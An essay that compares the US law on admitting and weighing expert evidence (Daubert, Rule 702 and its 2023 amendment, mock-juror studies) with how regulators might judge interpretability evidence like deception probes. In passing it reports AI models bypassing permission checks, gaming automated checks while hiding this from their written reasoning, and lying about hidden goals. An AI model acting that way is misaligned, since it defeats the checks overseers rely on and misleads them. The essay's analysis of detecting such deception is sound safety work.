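# Admissibility versus weight: what it means for interpretability evidence to pass a reliability screen

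## What are admissibility, weight and interpretability evidence?

Courts in the United States ask two separate questions about expert evidence. Admissibility concerns whether the people deciding a case may consider the evidence at all. Weight concerns how far the evidence, once they may consider it, should move them. AI developers and regulators face much the same pair of questions about interpretability evidence, meaning findings that researchers draw from an AI model's internal activity or its weights, as opposed to its outputs. (A model's "weights" are the numbers it acquires in training. The clash with the legal word is an accident.)

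Suppose a developer has a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a property such as deception from a model's internal activity. On test transcripts that the developer has sorted into honest and deceptive, the probe flags nearly all of the deceptive ones and few of the honest ones. The developer then runs the probe on thousands of conversations with a new model, and it flags none of them. The developer sends this result to a regulator as a reason to allow the model's release. The regulator has to decide whether it may consider the result and, if so, how much the result proves.

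The two questions can have different answers. The regulator might agree that the developer built and tested the probe competently, and still think the result proves little because the new model differs from the ones in the tests. Real probes have had both kinds of problem. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a deception probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. A replication in *Did you lie?* (2026) found a discrepancy in the released code that set the probe's threshold, and after a correction the figure fell to 73.2%. The same paper notes that probes of this type did poorly on another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The threshold problem affects whether anyone should have relied on the 96% figure at all. The Haiku result is harder to classify, because it doesn't undermine the probe's results on other models but makes it doubtful that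 they carry over to a new one. Federal courts have disagreed for years about whether that kind of doubt affects admissibility or weight.

### Who decides what

In a US jury trial, the judge decides admissibility and the jury decides weight. The jury is the factfinder, which means it decides disputed facts and returns the verdict. In a trial without a jury, the judge is also the factfinder.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* shows how two pieces of admissible evidence can differ in weight. The police find type A blood at a crime scene, and the accused has type A blood. If the accused is guilty, the match is certain. If the accused is innocent and half of the possible suspects have type A blood, the chance of a match is 50%. The match is therefore twice as probable if the accused is guilty, a likelihood ratio of 2:1. If only a quarter of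 the suspects had that blood type, the ratio would be 4:1. A court could admit the match in either case, but the jury should give it more weight when the blood type is rarer.

On one of the two views the encyclopedia sets out, weight also depends on what else the factfinder knows. A husband's history of violence has almost no weight if his wife died falling down an escalator while out shopping, but it has considerable weight if she died of injuries at home and the question is whether she fell or he attacked her. The same should hold for the probe. A regulator who has no other reason to suspect the new model of lying will read the clean result differently from one who has just seen the model falsify a log.

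Courts also consider sufficiency, which is whether all the admitted evidence together could justify the conclusion under the required standard of proof. The encyclopedia includes sufficiency under the broad heading of weight, but in a jury trial the judge decides it as a separate step. The Second Circuit's *In Re Joint Eastern & Southern District Asbestos Litigation* (1995) involved all three questions. John Maiorana, a sheet metal worker, died of colon cancer at 40, and his widow sued the maker of an asbestos spray. Both sides brought experts and epidemiological studies, and nobody on appeal disputed that the studies were admissible. The jury found for the widow. The trial judge then reviewed the studies himself, found the link between asbestos and colon cancer weak and inconsistent, and set the verdict aside for insufficient evidence.

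The appeals court reinstated the verdict. Some of the widow's studies had found death rates from colon cancer 1.62, 1.85 and 2.27 times the expected rate. The court thought the judge's criticisms of their methods might reduce the studies' weight but did not justify treating them as worthless. The judge could ask whether any reasonable jury could have reached this verdict on the evidence as a whole, but choosing between the experts was the jury's job. The court also observed that a judge rules on the admissibility of each item separately, whereas sufficiency depends on all of a party's evidence taken together.

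One reason for having the judge decide admissibility is that jurors can't unhear evidence. Hawaii copied the federal rule that gives this decision to the judge, and the commentary in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Rule 104 Preliminary questions* (1980) quotes a standard treatise on the alternative, which is to let the jury hear doubtful evidence and tell them to disregard it unless they first find some disputed fact to be true. According to the treatise, the jurors would have heard the evidence anyway, so the exclusion would probably fail in its purpose. Another familiar explanation is that judges developed exclusion rules to keep untrained jurors from hearing the kinds of evidence they were likely to overrate. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports this explanation along with historians' doubts about it. Under Rule 104, a party whose opponent's evidence is admitted may still argue to the jury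 that it deserves little weight.

### The *Daubert* test

The leading case on expert evidence is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. Before then, most courts followed *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision that required a scientific technique to have won "general acceptance" in its field. The court in *Frye* excluded lie-detector evidence because scientists had not generally accepted the technique. In *Daubert*, the plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical analysis and a reanalysis of published epidemiological data, and the trial court excluded their testimony under *Frye*.

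The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was not the sole test. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the trial judge must act as a gatekeeper and make sure that scientific testimony is both relevant and reliable. The side offering the testimony has to show that its reliability is more likely than not, a requirement that a 2023 amendment to the rule spelled out. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a guide for federal judges, lists the factors that the Court offered for judging reliability:

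- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- how often it gives wrong answers, so far as anyone knows;
- whether there are standards for carrying it out, and people keep to them;
- how widely the relevant scientific community accepts it.

The Court meant the list as a flexible guide, and no single factor is decisive. As the National Academies explain, the party offering an expert does not have to prove that the expert is right to show that the testimony is reliable. Two experts who use sound methods but reach opposite conclusions can both testify. A judge who admits a technique has found it reliable enough for the jury to consider, and the jury may still give it no weight.

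Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that *Daubert* would make judges into "amateur scientists". A regulator assessing a probe might share his concern, because applying the *Daubert* factors requires some understanding of what the technique does.

### What interpretability methods produce

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next piece of text. Researchers call the numbers at the intermediate layers activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as trying to work out what a model has learned and what drives its behaviour, which takes more than watching its outputs. The methods a regulator is likely to meet differ considerably in what they produce.

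A probe is a classifier that scores a model's activations for a given property. To build one, researchers collect transcripts, label each as containing the property or not, record the model's activations on each, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The most common kind, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and one position in the text and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Someone then has to choose the score above which the probe raises a flag, and this choice can greatly change how much the probe detects. A probe for falsified statements in *AgentDecept* (2026) caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

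The labels matter as much as the threshold because they determine what the score measures. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts. To keep the labels clean, they targeted knowing falsehoods, statements that the model itself takes to be false, rather than "deception". A clean result from these probes would therefore not be evidence that a model isn't misleading people with true statements. The probes could, however, detect knowing falsehoods that no reader could identify from the transcripts. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them was lying. The researchers left out the models' written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same form. The probe flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones.

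Other results are less encouraging. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports that detectors working from activations did much worse on models that researchers had first confirmed held the beliefs they were denying, while another model that read the written reasoning still did well. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single all-purpose probe brought only a small improvement, and that matching probes to particular types of deception could bring a much larger one. It therefore probably makes little sense to ask whether probes are reliable in general. Hollinsworth and colleagues validated particular probes on particular models against a particular definition of lying, and a regulator would have to ask equally specific questions about the developer's probe.

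A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these items features, and name each one by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The output is a list of the features active at a given moment, with their strengths. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on a report that Anthropic published in April 2026 about one of its models, describes a case in which the model was writing a workaround for a setting that blocked it from skipping permission checks. The active features included ones that researchers had named "evasion/bypassing" and "concealed/hidden/covert". Unlike with a probe, researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. However, the names are human interpretations, and Barez and colleagues list as a known problem that the features can change when researchers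 retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

In activation steering, a researcher adds a chosen pattern to a running model's activations, or removes one, and observes how the model's behaviour changes. According to the same notes, Anthropic's researchers found that adding patterns associated with feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act more destructively, while patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Steering is an experiment, whereas a probe only observes the model and can detect something that merely accompanies lying. If adding a pattern reliably changes what the model does, the pattern has at least some causal influence, though the altered model may behave in ways that the unaltered one never would.

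Other tools, sometimes called activation verbalizers, translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, akulakov recounts a case from an Anthropic report in which the tool's text described a piece of the model's code as a trick to get past automated checks, while the model's written reasoning mentioned nothing of the kind. A regulator can read such output without any training, which makes it attractive but is also a reason for care, because the translation may be inaccurate and someone has to test the tool.

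### Where this evidence enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a broad claim, such as "this model will not sabotage the company using it", and breaks it into narrower ones until each rests on something people can check.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) makes roughly this kind of argument about Claude Opus 4, using capability evaluations, alignment audits (searches for unwanted goals and behaviour), monitoring data and earlier experience. Anthropic itself concluded that the argument also covered the later model Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The regulator had the same problem with the probe, which was whether old evidence applies to a newer model.

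Most of the evidence in such an argument comes from watching what the model does, and a model that can deceive its testers could invalidate all of it. In its later risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues more generally in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that without reliable ways of detecting deception, nobody can trust evaluations to show what a model is really disposed to do.

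Interpretability evidence tends to support safety claims indirectly. A clean probe result, for example, supports the narrow claim that the model was not lying during the tests, and the tests in turn support broader claims about whether the model is safe. Admissibility is whether the result may be used to support the narrow claim at all, and weight is how strongly it supports that claim. Sufficiency is whether the whole argument justifies release, and even an excellent probe could do almost nothing to settle that.

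### Where the courtroom analogy strains

The law of expert evidence relies heavily on the opposing party in a trial. A federal judge does not have to make findings under Rule 702 unless somebody objects to the expert. Once the evidence is admitted, the *Daubert* Court expected the other side to attack its weak points through cross-examination and contrary evidence. A developer's safety argument often has nobody in that role. The developer may choose the probe, run it and write up the result, and if the threshold code has a fault, no opposing expert is paid to find it. When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court, the judges were wary of research that experts had done expressly to testify, and wanted some objective sign that the method was sound. There is the same reason to be wary of a probe that a company builds to support its own release decision.

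There is usually no jury either. The official who decides whether the probe result deserves consideration will normally also weigh it, and will already have read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a long-running dispute about whether exclusion rules make sense in that situation. Some scholars see little point in excluding evidence the judge cannot forget. Others reply that professionals share jurors' failings and may also overrate their own judgement, so a fixed rule could still produce fewer mistakes overall. According to the encyclopedia, there is no strong empirical basis for assuming that it would.

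Perhaps the largest difference between courts and AI regulators is the standard of proof. Evidence can only be sufficient relative to some standard, and a court always has one. In most civil cases, the claim must be more likely true than not. "Acceptably safe" sets no such threshold. A regulator couldn't simply borrow the civil standard, because it would then have to approve a model it found only slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous.

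## Where does evidence law draw the line between admissibility and weight?

In a civil case that depends on expert evidence, the judge first decides whether the expert's work is more likely than not reliable enough for the jury to hear. At the end of the case, the jury uses the same "more likely than not" standard to decide whether the plaintiff has proved the claim. Federal courts have disagreed for decades about how much the judge's test covers. In 2023 the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence said that many judges had been leaving matters they should have decided themselves to the jury, as questions of weight.

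### What Rule 702 requires

Rule 702 requires an expert to be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the expert must also show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements, labeled (a) to (d) in the rule.

Part (a) requires the expert's specialised knowledge to help the factfinder understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact. This is mainly a test of relevance. A probe for lying would fail this test in a dispute over whether a model can write malware, however well the probe detects lies.

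Under part (b), the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data. The Ninth Circuit enforced this part in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, used differential etiology, which means listing every possible cause of an illness and eliminating them until the most likely one remains. The expert eliminated obesity because a fact sheet, whose author nobody could identify, listed Engilis as "negative" for it. Monsanto's lawyers then showed the expert medical records with a body mass index of about 33, where 30 counts as obese, and he conceded that he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese. He then claimed that obesity doesn't cause this kind of cancer, though his report had not discussed the question and he knew of studies that found a link. The trial judge excluded his opinion,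 and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Judge Morgan Christen wrote that the issue was whether the expert had a sufficient basis for his statement that Engilis was not obese when he made it, regardless of whether the statement was true.

Part (c) requires reliable principles and methods, and most of the *Daubert* factors bear on it. The oncologist easily met this requirement, since courts generally accept differential etiology.

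Part (d) concerns the step from the method to the opinion. Until 2023, the rule required the expert to have "reliably applied" the method to the facts of the case. Now the opinion must reflect a reliable application, so a judge can exclude a conclusion that goes beyond what the method can support. An opinion based on a deception probe could fail part (d) if the developer set the probe's threshold with faulty code, or if the developer ran the probe correctly on a few thousand conversations but then concluded that the model never lies.

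The judge decides all of this under Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary questions about admissibility. Rule 104(b) sets a lower bar for evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. The judge admits such evidence if a reasonable jury could find that fact. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 35% chance that an expert applied a method correctly, but accepts that a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not. The jury would hear the testimony under 104(b) but not under 104(a).

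The "more likely than not" standard applies to the testimony's reliability, not its truth. Otherwise opposing experts could never both testify, because two contradictory claims can't both be more likely true than false. The Third Circuit drew this distinction in 1994, and the Second Circuit repeated it in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026). The two questions overlap somewhat, because the Supreme Court allowed judges in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) to exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great.

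### Shaky evidence and insufficient evidence

Some testimony meets all four requirements and still looks weak. The *Daubert* Court named three "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". The other side can cross-examine the expert, which may bring out a small sample or an unchecked assumption. It can also present contrary evidence, including its own experts. The judge can instruct the jury carefully on the burden of proof, so that jurors know which side loses if they remain unsure. Because of this burden, a defendant can win without disproving anything.

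In its next sentence, which gets much less attention, the Court adds that a judge who has admitted the evidence may still conclude that it would not allow a reasonable juror to find the claim more likely true than not. The judge can then end the case by summary judgment before trial or by directing a judgment during it. This is the test of sufficiency, and one of the Court's examples was an earlier lawsuit over Bendectin, the same drug as in *Daubert*. In *Brock v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1989), experts testified that the drug had caused a child's limb defect, and the jury found for her family. The Fifth Circuit reviewed the studies behind the experts' opinions and reversed, deciding that the family had not proved its case without statistically significant epidemiological evidence linking Bendectin to such defects. It did not hold that the trial judge should have excluded the testimony.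 John Maiorana's widow, whose asbestos verdict survived the same kind of review, did have epidemiological studies supporting her claim.

Exclusion can end a case too. Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup caused his cancer, so Monsanto won as soon as the judge excluded the oncologist's testimony. But when a party has other evidence, testimony too weak to support a claim on its own can still add to it, whereas excluded testimony adds nothing. Similarly, in a safety case, a clean probe result that falls far short of justifying release might still count alongside behavioural tests and monitoring data, provided the probe was reliable enough to consider.

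### How reliability became a question of weight

Courts were already in the habit of leaving an expert's factual basis to the jury before *Daubert*. In *Viterbo v. Dow Chemical* (1987), the Fifth Circuit stated as a general rule that questions about the bases and sources of an expert's opinion affect its weight rather than its admissibility. The court still upheld the expert's exclusion because his opinion had so little support, though later courts have quoted the general rule more readily than that outcome.

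*Daubert* left the matter unsettled. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), Daniel Capra, a law professor and since 1996 the reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, writes that "there is language in Daubert for everyone." A judge inclined to admit testimony could cite the passage on shaky evidence, or another on the "liberal thrust" of the federal rules. A stricter judge could cite a footnote requiring the offering party to prove reliability under Rule 104(a).

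In 2000 the committee tried to settle the question by adding what are now parts (b), (c) and (d) to Rule 702. It explained in a note that the party offering the expert had to prove each of them by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning "more likely than not". But the standard did not appear in the text of the rule, and many courts continued to hold that a thin factual basis or a misapplied method affected only weight. A 2015 law review article by David Bernstein and Eric Lasker collected examples, and Capra brought it to the committee. He thought these courts were in effect applying the lower standard of Rule 104(b), asking whether a jury could find the testimony reliable instead of deciding for themselves whether it was.

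The Ninth Circuit had a reputation for leniency. Faegre Drinker's *Clearing the Weeds* (2025) quotes the judge in charge of the Roundup litigation as saying that the circuit seemed "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions" than others. Several of its decisions held that judges should lean towards admitting testimony under Rule 702 and leave difficult questions to the jury. These decisions misread the passage in *Daubert*, where the Court was describing how to handle evidence that is shaky *but admissible*. Testimony does not meet Rule 702 just because cross-examination could expose its weaknesses. As Christen observes, a judge must still find shaky testimony admissible before the jury weighs its faults.

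*Sardis v. Overhead Door*, which the Fourth Circuit decided in 2021, is an example of the problem. Evangelos Sardis died after a fall at work while handling a boxed garage-door part. His estate sued the manufacturer, claiming that the box had badly designed hand holes and should have carried a warning. The manufacturer asked the trial judge to exclude the estate's two experts, one of whom had criticised the design without testing it. The judge refused because he thought the objections went to weight, and the jury awarded about $4.8 million. The Fourth Circuit held that the judge had handed his gatekeeping role to the jury. It reviewed the testimony itself, found it inadmissible, and ordered judgment for the manufacturer because the estate could not prove its claims without the experts. The court also cited the committee's draft amendment to Rule 702 as consistent with existing law.

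### The 2023 amendment

The amendment grew partly out of an effort to set standards for forensic testimony. In 2016 Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic science for a council of presidential advisers, called Capra and asked whether the committee could write a note setting such standards. Capra explained that the committee could write notes only to accompany an amendment, so Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" and attach the note to that.

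It could not, but a symposium the following year convinced Capra that forensic experts routinely overstated their conclusions, often using subjective methods with no known error rate. He drafted a clause forbidding experts to claim more than their methods could support. The Department of Justice opposed it and pointed to its own guidelines for forensic witnesses. Some committee members worried about endless arguments over wording, such as whether an accident investigator may testify that a driver "definitely" caused a crash. The committee compromised on the small change to part (d). Its note advised forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their methods are subjective, and judges to obtain an estimate of a method's error rate where possible.

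The committee also hesitated to add the standard of proof to the text of Rule 702. The "more likely than not" standard already applied, so adding it might do little more than tell the courts "we meant what we said". It might also encourage lawyers to argue that the standard did not apply to other rules that left it unstated. Judge Patrick Schiltz, who chaired the committee, replied that the standard was far from obvious. A judge looking for it would find a brief statement in the long note from 2000 and a footnote in *Daubert* that referred to an earlier case about Rule 104(a). The text of Rule 104(a) does not state a standard of proof.

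The committee therefore put the standard into Rule 702. The draft it published for comment used "preponderance of the evidence", according to Open Casebook, but the final version uses "more likely than not". In its note, the committee observed that many courts had treated the sufficiency of an expert's basis and the application of the expert's method as questions of weight. It called those rulings "an incorrect application of Rules 702 and 104(a)".

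Defence lawyers wanted the committee to name the offending cases, but it declined. One reason, Capra explains, was that a judge may have found the expert's basis more likely than not sufficient without saying so, and written only that a defect goes to weight. Such a ruling would be correct, because after that finding the remaining criticisms do go to weight, and the other side can put them to the jury.

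### Has the line moved?

Two appellate rulings in 2025 took a firm view of the judge's duty. In *EcoFactor v. Google*, a patent case, EcoFactor's damages expert testified that three earlier licences showed the industry accepted a particular royalty per unit. Cleary Gottlieb's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* reports that the trial judge denied Google's motion to exclude him and that the jury awarded $20,019,300. A three-judge panel of the Federal Circuit upheld the award. According to Mondaq's *Gatekeeping Reasserted*, the panel was wary of making the admissibility standard too strict and taking over the jury's role.

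The full court disagreed and sent the case back for a new trial on damages. The licences were for lump sums, and the court held that they did not give the expert sufficient facts or data for his claim about a per-unit rate. The Fed Circuit Blog quotes the court's remark that the trial judge "gave no rationale" for admitting the testimony. But the ruling may have limited reach in scientific disputes. As Sterne Kessler's *Federal Circuit in EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC Probes the Limits* explains, the majority treated the dispute over the licences as one of contract interpretation, which is a question of law that appeals judges decide afresh. Judges are less qualified to reject the conclusions of an expert in epidemiology or neural networks.

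In the other ruling, *Engilis*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that its earlier decisions had created a presumption in favour of admission. Judge Christen applied the old text of the rule because the trial judge had ruled two weeks before the amendment took effect, but added that the result would have been the same under the new text.

That remark supports people who think the amendment changed very little. Trial Magazine (2025), published by an association of plaintiffs' lawyers, points out that most of the text is unchanged. *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, from the law firm RumbergerKirk, similarly describes the amendment as a restatement of the proper standard. *Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2023), a law review article from shortly before the change, agrees that the burden had always been on the party offering the expert. The disagreement is about what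 the old law was. If it always required judges to check an expert's basis and application, then the lenient decisions were mistakes and courts should stop citing them. Many plaintiffs' lawyers understood the old law differently. They objected in their comments on the draft that the threshold was too high and that the amendment would abolish an existing presumption that expert testimony is reliable. Capra took these comments as evidence that the amendment was needed.

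Their worry about the jury is harder to dismiss. A judge who examines every choice an expert made may end up deciding the scientific dispute and calling the decision a ruling on reliability. The Second Circuit thought this had happened in *Rutledge*, decided in July 2026. Hundreds of families claimed that acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, had caused autism or ADHD in children whose mothers took it during pregnancy. No study has established that it does, and the court was careful not to decide the question. The trial judge had excluded all five of the plaintiffs' original experts. The Second Circuit reversed her on three and upheld her on two.

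The leading expert, the epidemiologist Andrea Baccarelli, assessed autism and ADHD together using the Bradford Hill criteria, a list of considerations for judging whether a statistical association is causal. The trial judge thought combining the two conditions was unreliable because they have different diagnostic criteria and because it could hide gaps in the evidence for each. The appeals court replied that epidemiologists often assess several outcomes together, and that Johnson & Johnson's own scientists had done so when they reviewed the drug. The trial judge had also faulted Baccarelli for finding a dose-response relationship (more exposure, more harm) in studies that did not record doses. Baccarelli had measured exposure by the number of days on which women took the drug, as other researchers do. The appeals court said his analysis might still fail to convince a jury "for precisely the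 reasons that the district court identifies".

Robert Cabrera used the Bradford Hill criteria too, but the court upheld his exclusion because he had not properly weighed the criteria or drawn them together. It also upheld the exclusion of Stan Louie, who put the danger at 28 or more days of use but did not explain how he derived that figure from the studies. The court left to the jury choices that other scientists also make, but it let the trial judge exclude experts who named a respectable method and then skipped a step or failed to explain one.

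Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* says the decision confirms that the amendment was no "sea change". Critics think the decision takes the law backwards. Bernstein, the co-author of the 2015 article, complains in Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026) that the court relied on cases from before the amendments and showed the trial judge too little deference. He objects most to the court describing gatekeeping as a way to protect juries from "junk science", since plenty of testimony that is not junk still fails Rule 702. Alexander (2026), in *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, argues that the court considered whether the experts' methods were generally accepted but neglected whether the experts had applied them reliably.

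Bernstein is right about the text, which requires reliability and does not mention junk. Alexander's criticism seems only partly fair, given what happened to Cabrera and Louie. The court did consider how the experts applied their methods, but it judged Baccarelli's application largely by what other researchers in his field do. That works reasonably well in epidemiology, where researchers have had decades to debate their methods. In a field as young as interpretability, a practice may be common even though nobody has examined it closely. Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits* reports that the Second Circuit refused the defendants' request to reconsider.

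Judges find the line difficult to draw. Lowenstein Sandler reports that Judge Adalberto Jordan of the Eleventh Circuit called the boundary between gatekeeper and decision-maker "unintelligible" at an October 2025 hearing about the heartburn drug Zantac. But *Sardis* and *EcoFactor* did not depend on exactly where the line lies, because in *Sardis* the trial judge used the word "weight" in place of a finding on reliability, and in *EcoFactor* the trial judge gave no reasons at all. The jurors therefore had to judge testimony that had not been screened for reliability, and they may well have assumed that it had been.

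An AI regulator could do the same thing in good faith. If a developer disclosed that it had never validated its probe on the new model, the regulator might promise to bear this in mind when weighing the result. That would skip the question of whether the probe works well enough on this model for its result to be informative at all. The deception probe whose detection rate fell from 96% to 73.2% after a correction to its threshold code had both kinds of defect. Missing about 27% of deceptive responses is a matter of weight, because a regulator who knows the figure can allow for it. The faulty threshold is a matter of admissibility, because until somebody found it, a regulator would have been allowing for a miss rate of only 4%.

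## Do people trust evidence more because it passed a screen?

Judges can safely leave weight to jurors only if jurors don't take admission as a sign that the evidence is good. Psychologists have tested whether jurors make this inference, mostly using mock jurors, who read or watch a trial and say how they would decide it. More recently, researchers have studied a similar question about AI systems that carry a certificate.

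### The gatekeeper effect

In 2009 Nick Schweitzer and Michael Saks reported two experiments, with undergraduates as mock jurors, on whether people find scientific evidence more persuasive when they think a judge has screened it. According to *Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009), a blog post about the work, jurors' belief that a judge had found the evidence acceptable was a key predictor of how much they relied on it. Schweitzer and Saks called this the gatekeeper effect. They concluded that judges who admit an expert are "implicitly lending credence to the testimony", which helps the side that called the expert.

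The blog post also points out that many jurisdictions do not follow *Daubert*, so jurors there may give testimony credit for passing a check that no judge made. The jurors in *Sardis*, a federal case, could have made the same mistake.

If I can't assess a method myself, I should trust it somewhat more after learning that a competent person has checked it. The mistake is to count that check twice. Suppose a probe misses a quarter of lies and almost never flags an honest answer. A clean result is then about four times as probable if the answer is honest as if it is a lie, so a regulator who began at even odds should end up about 80% confident that the answer is honest. If the regulator then treats the probe's approval as further evidence of honesty, worth perhaps 2 to 1, that confidence rises to 89%. This increase is unjustified because the approval was a judgment about the probe rather than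 the model, and it was based on the same tests that established the probe's miss rate.

### Brain scans in court

The courtroom evidence most similar to a deception probe is probably lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity. McCabe, Castel and Rhodes (2011), in *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision‐Making*, gave 330 potential jurors a written summary of a criminal trial. Some versions included evidence from a polygraph, an fMRI scan or thermal imaging of the defendant's face that he was lying when he denied the crime. The fMRI evidence led to more guilty verdicts than the polygraph evidence, the thermal imaging evidence or no lie-detection evidence. When a cross-examination questioned the validity of the fMRI evidence, guilty verdicts fell to the same level as with no lie-detection evidence.

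This is encouraging for anyone who relies on cross-examination, but the jurors may have overcorrected. They seem to have gone from giving the scan a lot of weight to giving it none, though a technique with known weaknesses could still deserve some. The Psychologist reports that the researchers acknowledged the limits of using student jurors and written summaries, and thought juries should at least hear about the limitations of fMRI evidence. The jurors also decided alone, and a later study, *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Jury Decision Making*, found that individual verdicts differed from the verdicts groups reached after deliberating.

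The persuasive effect of brain images, one popular explanation for results like these, has not held up. The idea owes much to a 2008 paper by McCabe and Castel, in which people read summaries of invented neuroscience studies and thought the reasoning made more sense when a brain image accompanied it. Aono, Yaffe and Kober (2019), in *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, describe several failures to replicate their result. Gruber and Dickerson found no difference between a brain image, an artist's drawing of a head, a still from a film and no picture. Hook and Farah found that brain images did no better than stock photos or bar charts, and Michael and colleagues found no effect in much larger samples.

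The courtroom results agree. In *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), mock jurors considered whether a defendant's disorder had left him without the state of mind the crime required. Across four experiments and a meta-analysis of them, adding brain images to an expert's spoken neuroscience testimony did not change verdicts, recommended sentences or judgements of blame. Jurors found neuroscience more convincing than clinical psychology as evidence that the disorder reduced the defendant's self-control, but this didn't change their verdicts either.

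The effect of words about the brain is better supported. Aono and colleagues describe an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, who gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena and added irrelevant neuroscience to some of them. The addition made the bad explanations more satisfying but not the good ones. Michael and colleagues replicated the core finding in larger samples. I expect something similar with interpretability evidence. A weak argument that a model is safe may sound better with a paragraph about the model's internal features, even if those features have no bearing on the argument.

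None of this refutes the fMRI lie-detection result, because Aono and colleagues excluded lie-detection studies from their review. The jurors in that experiment also had more than a picture or some jargon. They had a scientific claim that the defendant was lying, which would be a good reason to convict if it were reliable.

### Do people notice flaws, and does help work?

In the Association for Psychological Science's *making science clear in court*, a psychologist recalls noticing as a graduate student that researchers kept asking whether psychological experts influenced verdicts and kept finding that they did. For the division between admissibility and weight, the more important question is whether flawed testimony influences people *less* than sound testimony.

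The evidence is mixed, and some of the null results are hard to interpret. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* found that cues about the quality of a study's methods had no effect on judgements of guilt. The researchers warn against concluding that quality doesn't matter to legal decisions, because their case summaries were short, the research always favoured innocence, and there was no other evidence to weigh it against.

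Attempts to help jurors evaluate evidence can make them more sensitive to its quality, so that strong evidence persuades them more than weak evidence does. They can also make jurors more sceptical of all evidence, which looks like an improvement if researchers only test weak evidence.

Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested both kinds in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. New Jersey had rewritten its jury instructions to explain how memory fails and how police can influence a witness to pick a suspect. In the study, 335 mock jurors watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a strong or a weak eyewitness identification, then heard either the new instruction or a standard one. The odds of a conviction were about two and a half times as high with the standard instruction. But jurors who heard the new instruction were no better at telling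 the strong identification from the weak one.

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera found in 2008 that an opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but did not help them recognise flawed research.

Cross-examination has worked better when it addresses the science. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene had mock jurors hear two opposing experts, one of whom relied on stronger research. Every juror heard a cross-examination about matters such as the experts' credentials, and half also heard questions that exposed flaws in the research. The questions about flaws made individual jurors more likely to side with the stronger research. In group discussions, however, jurors who favoured the stronger side were more persuasive when they talked about the experts themselves, so some groups reached the better verdict partly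 for reasons that had little to do with the science.

Telling people to ignore evidence is the least promising remedy. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* describes a 1950s experiment in which some mock jurors learned that the defendant had insurance. Jurors the judge told to disregard this awarded more money than jurors who heard it without objection. In a later meta-analysis, inadmissible evidence made convictions more likely even when the defence lawyer objected to it.

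### Certified and explained AI

Experiments on AI certificates test something close to the gatekeeper effect, because participants learn from the certificate that somebody has checked the system, but not how well it works. Results differ on how much a certificate affects trust.

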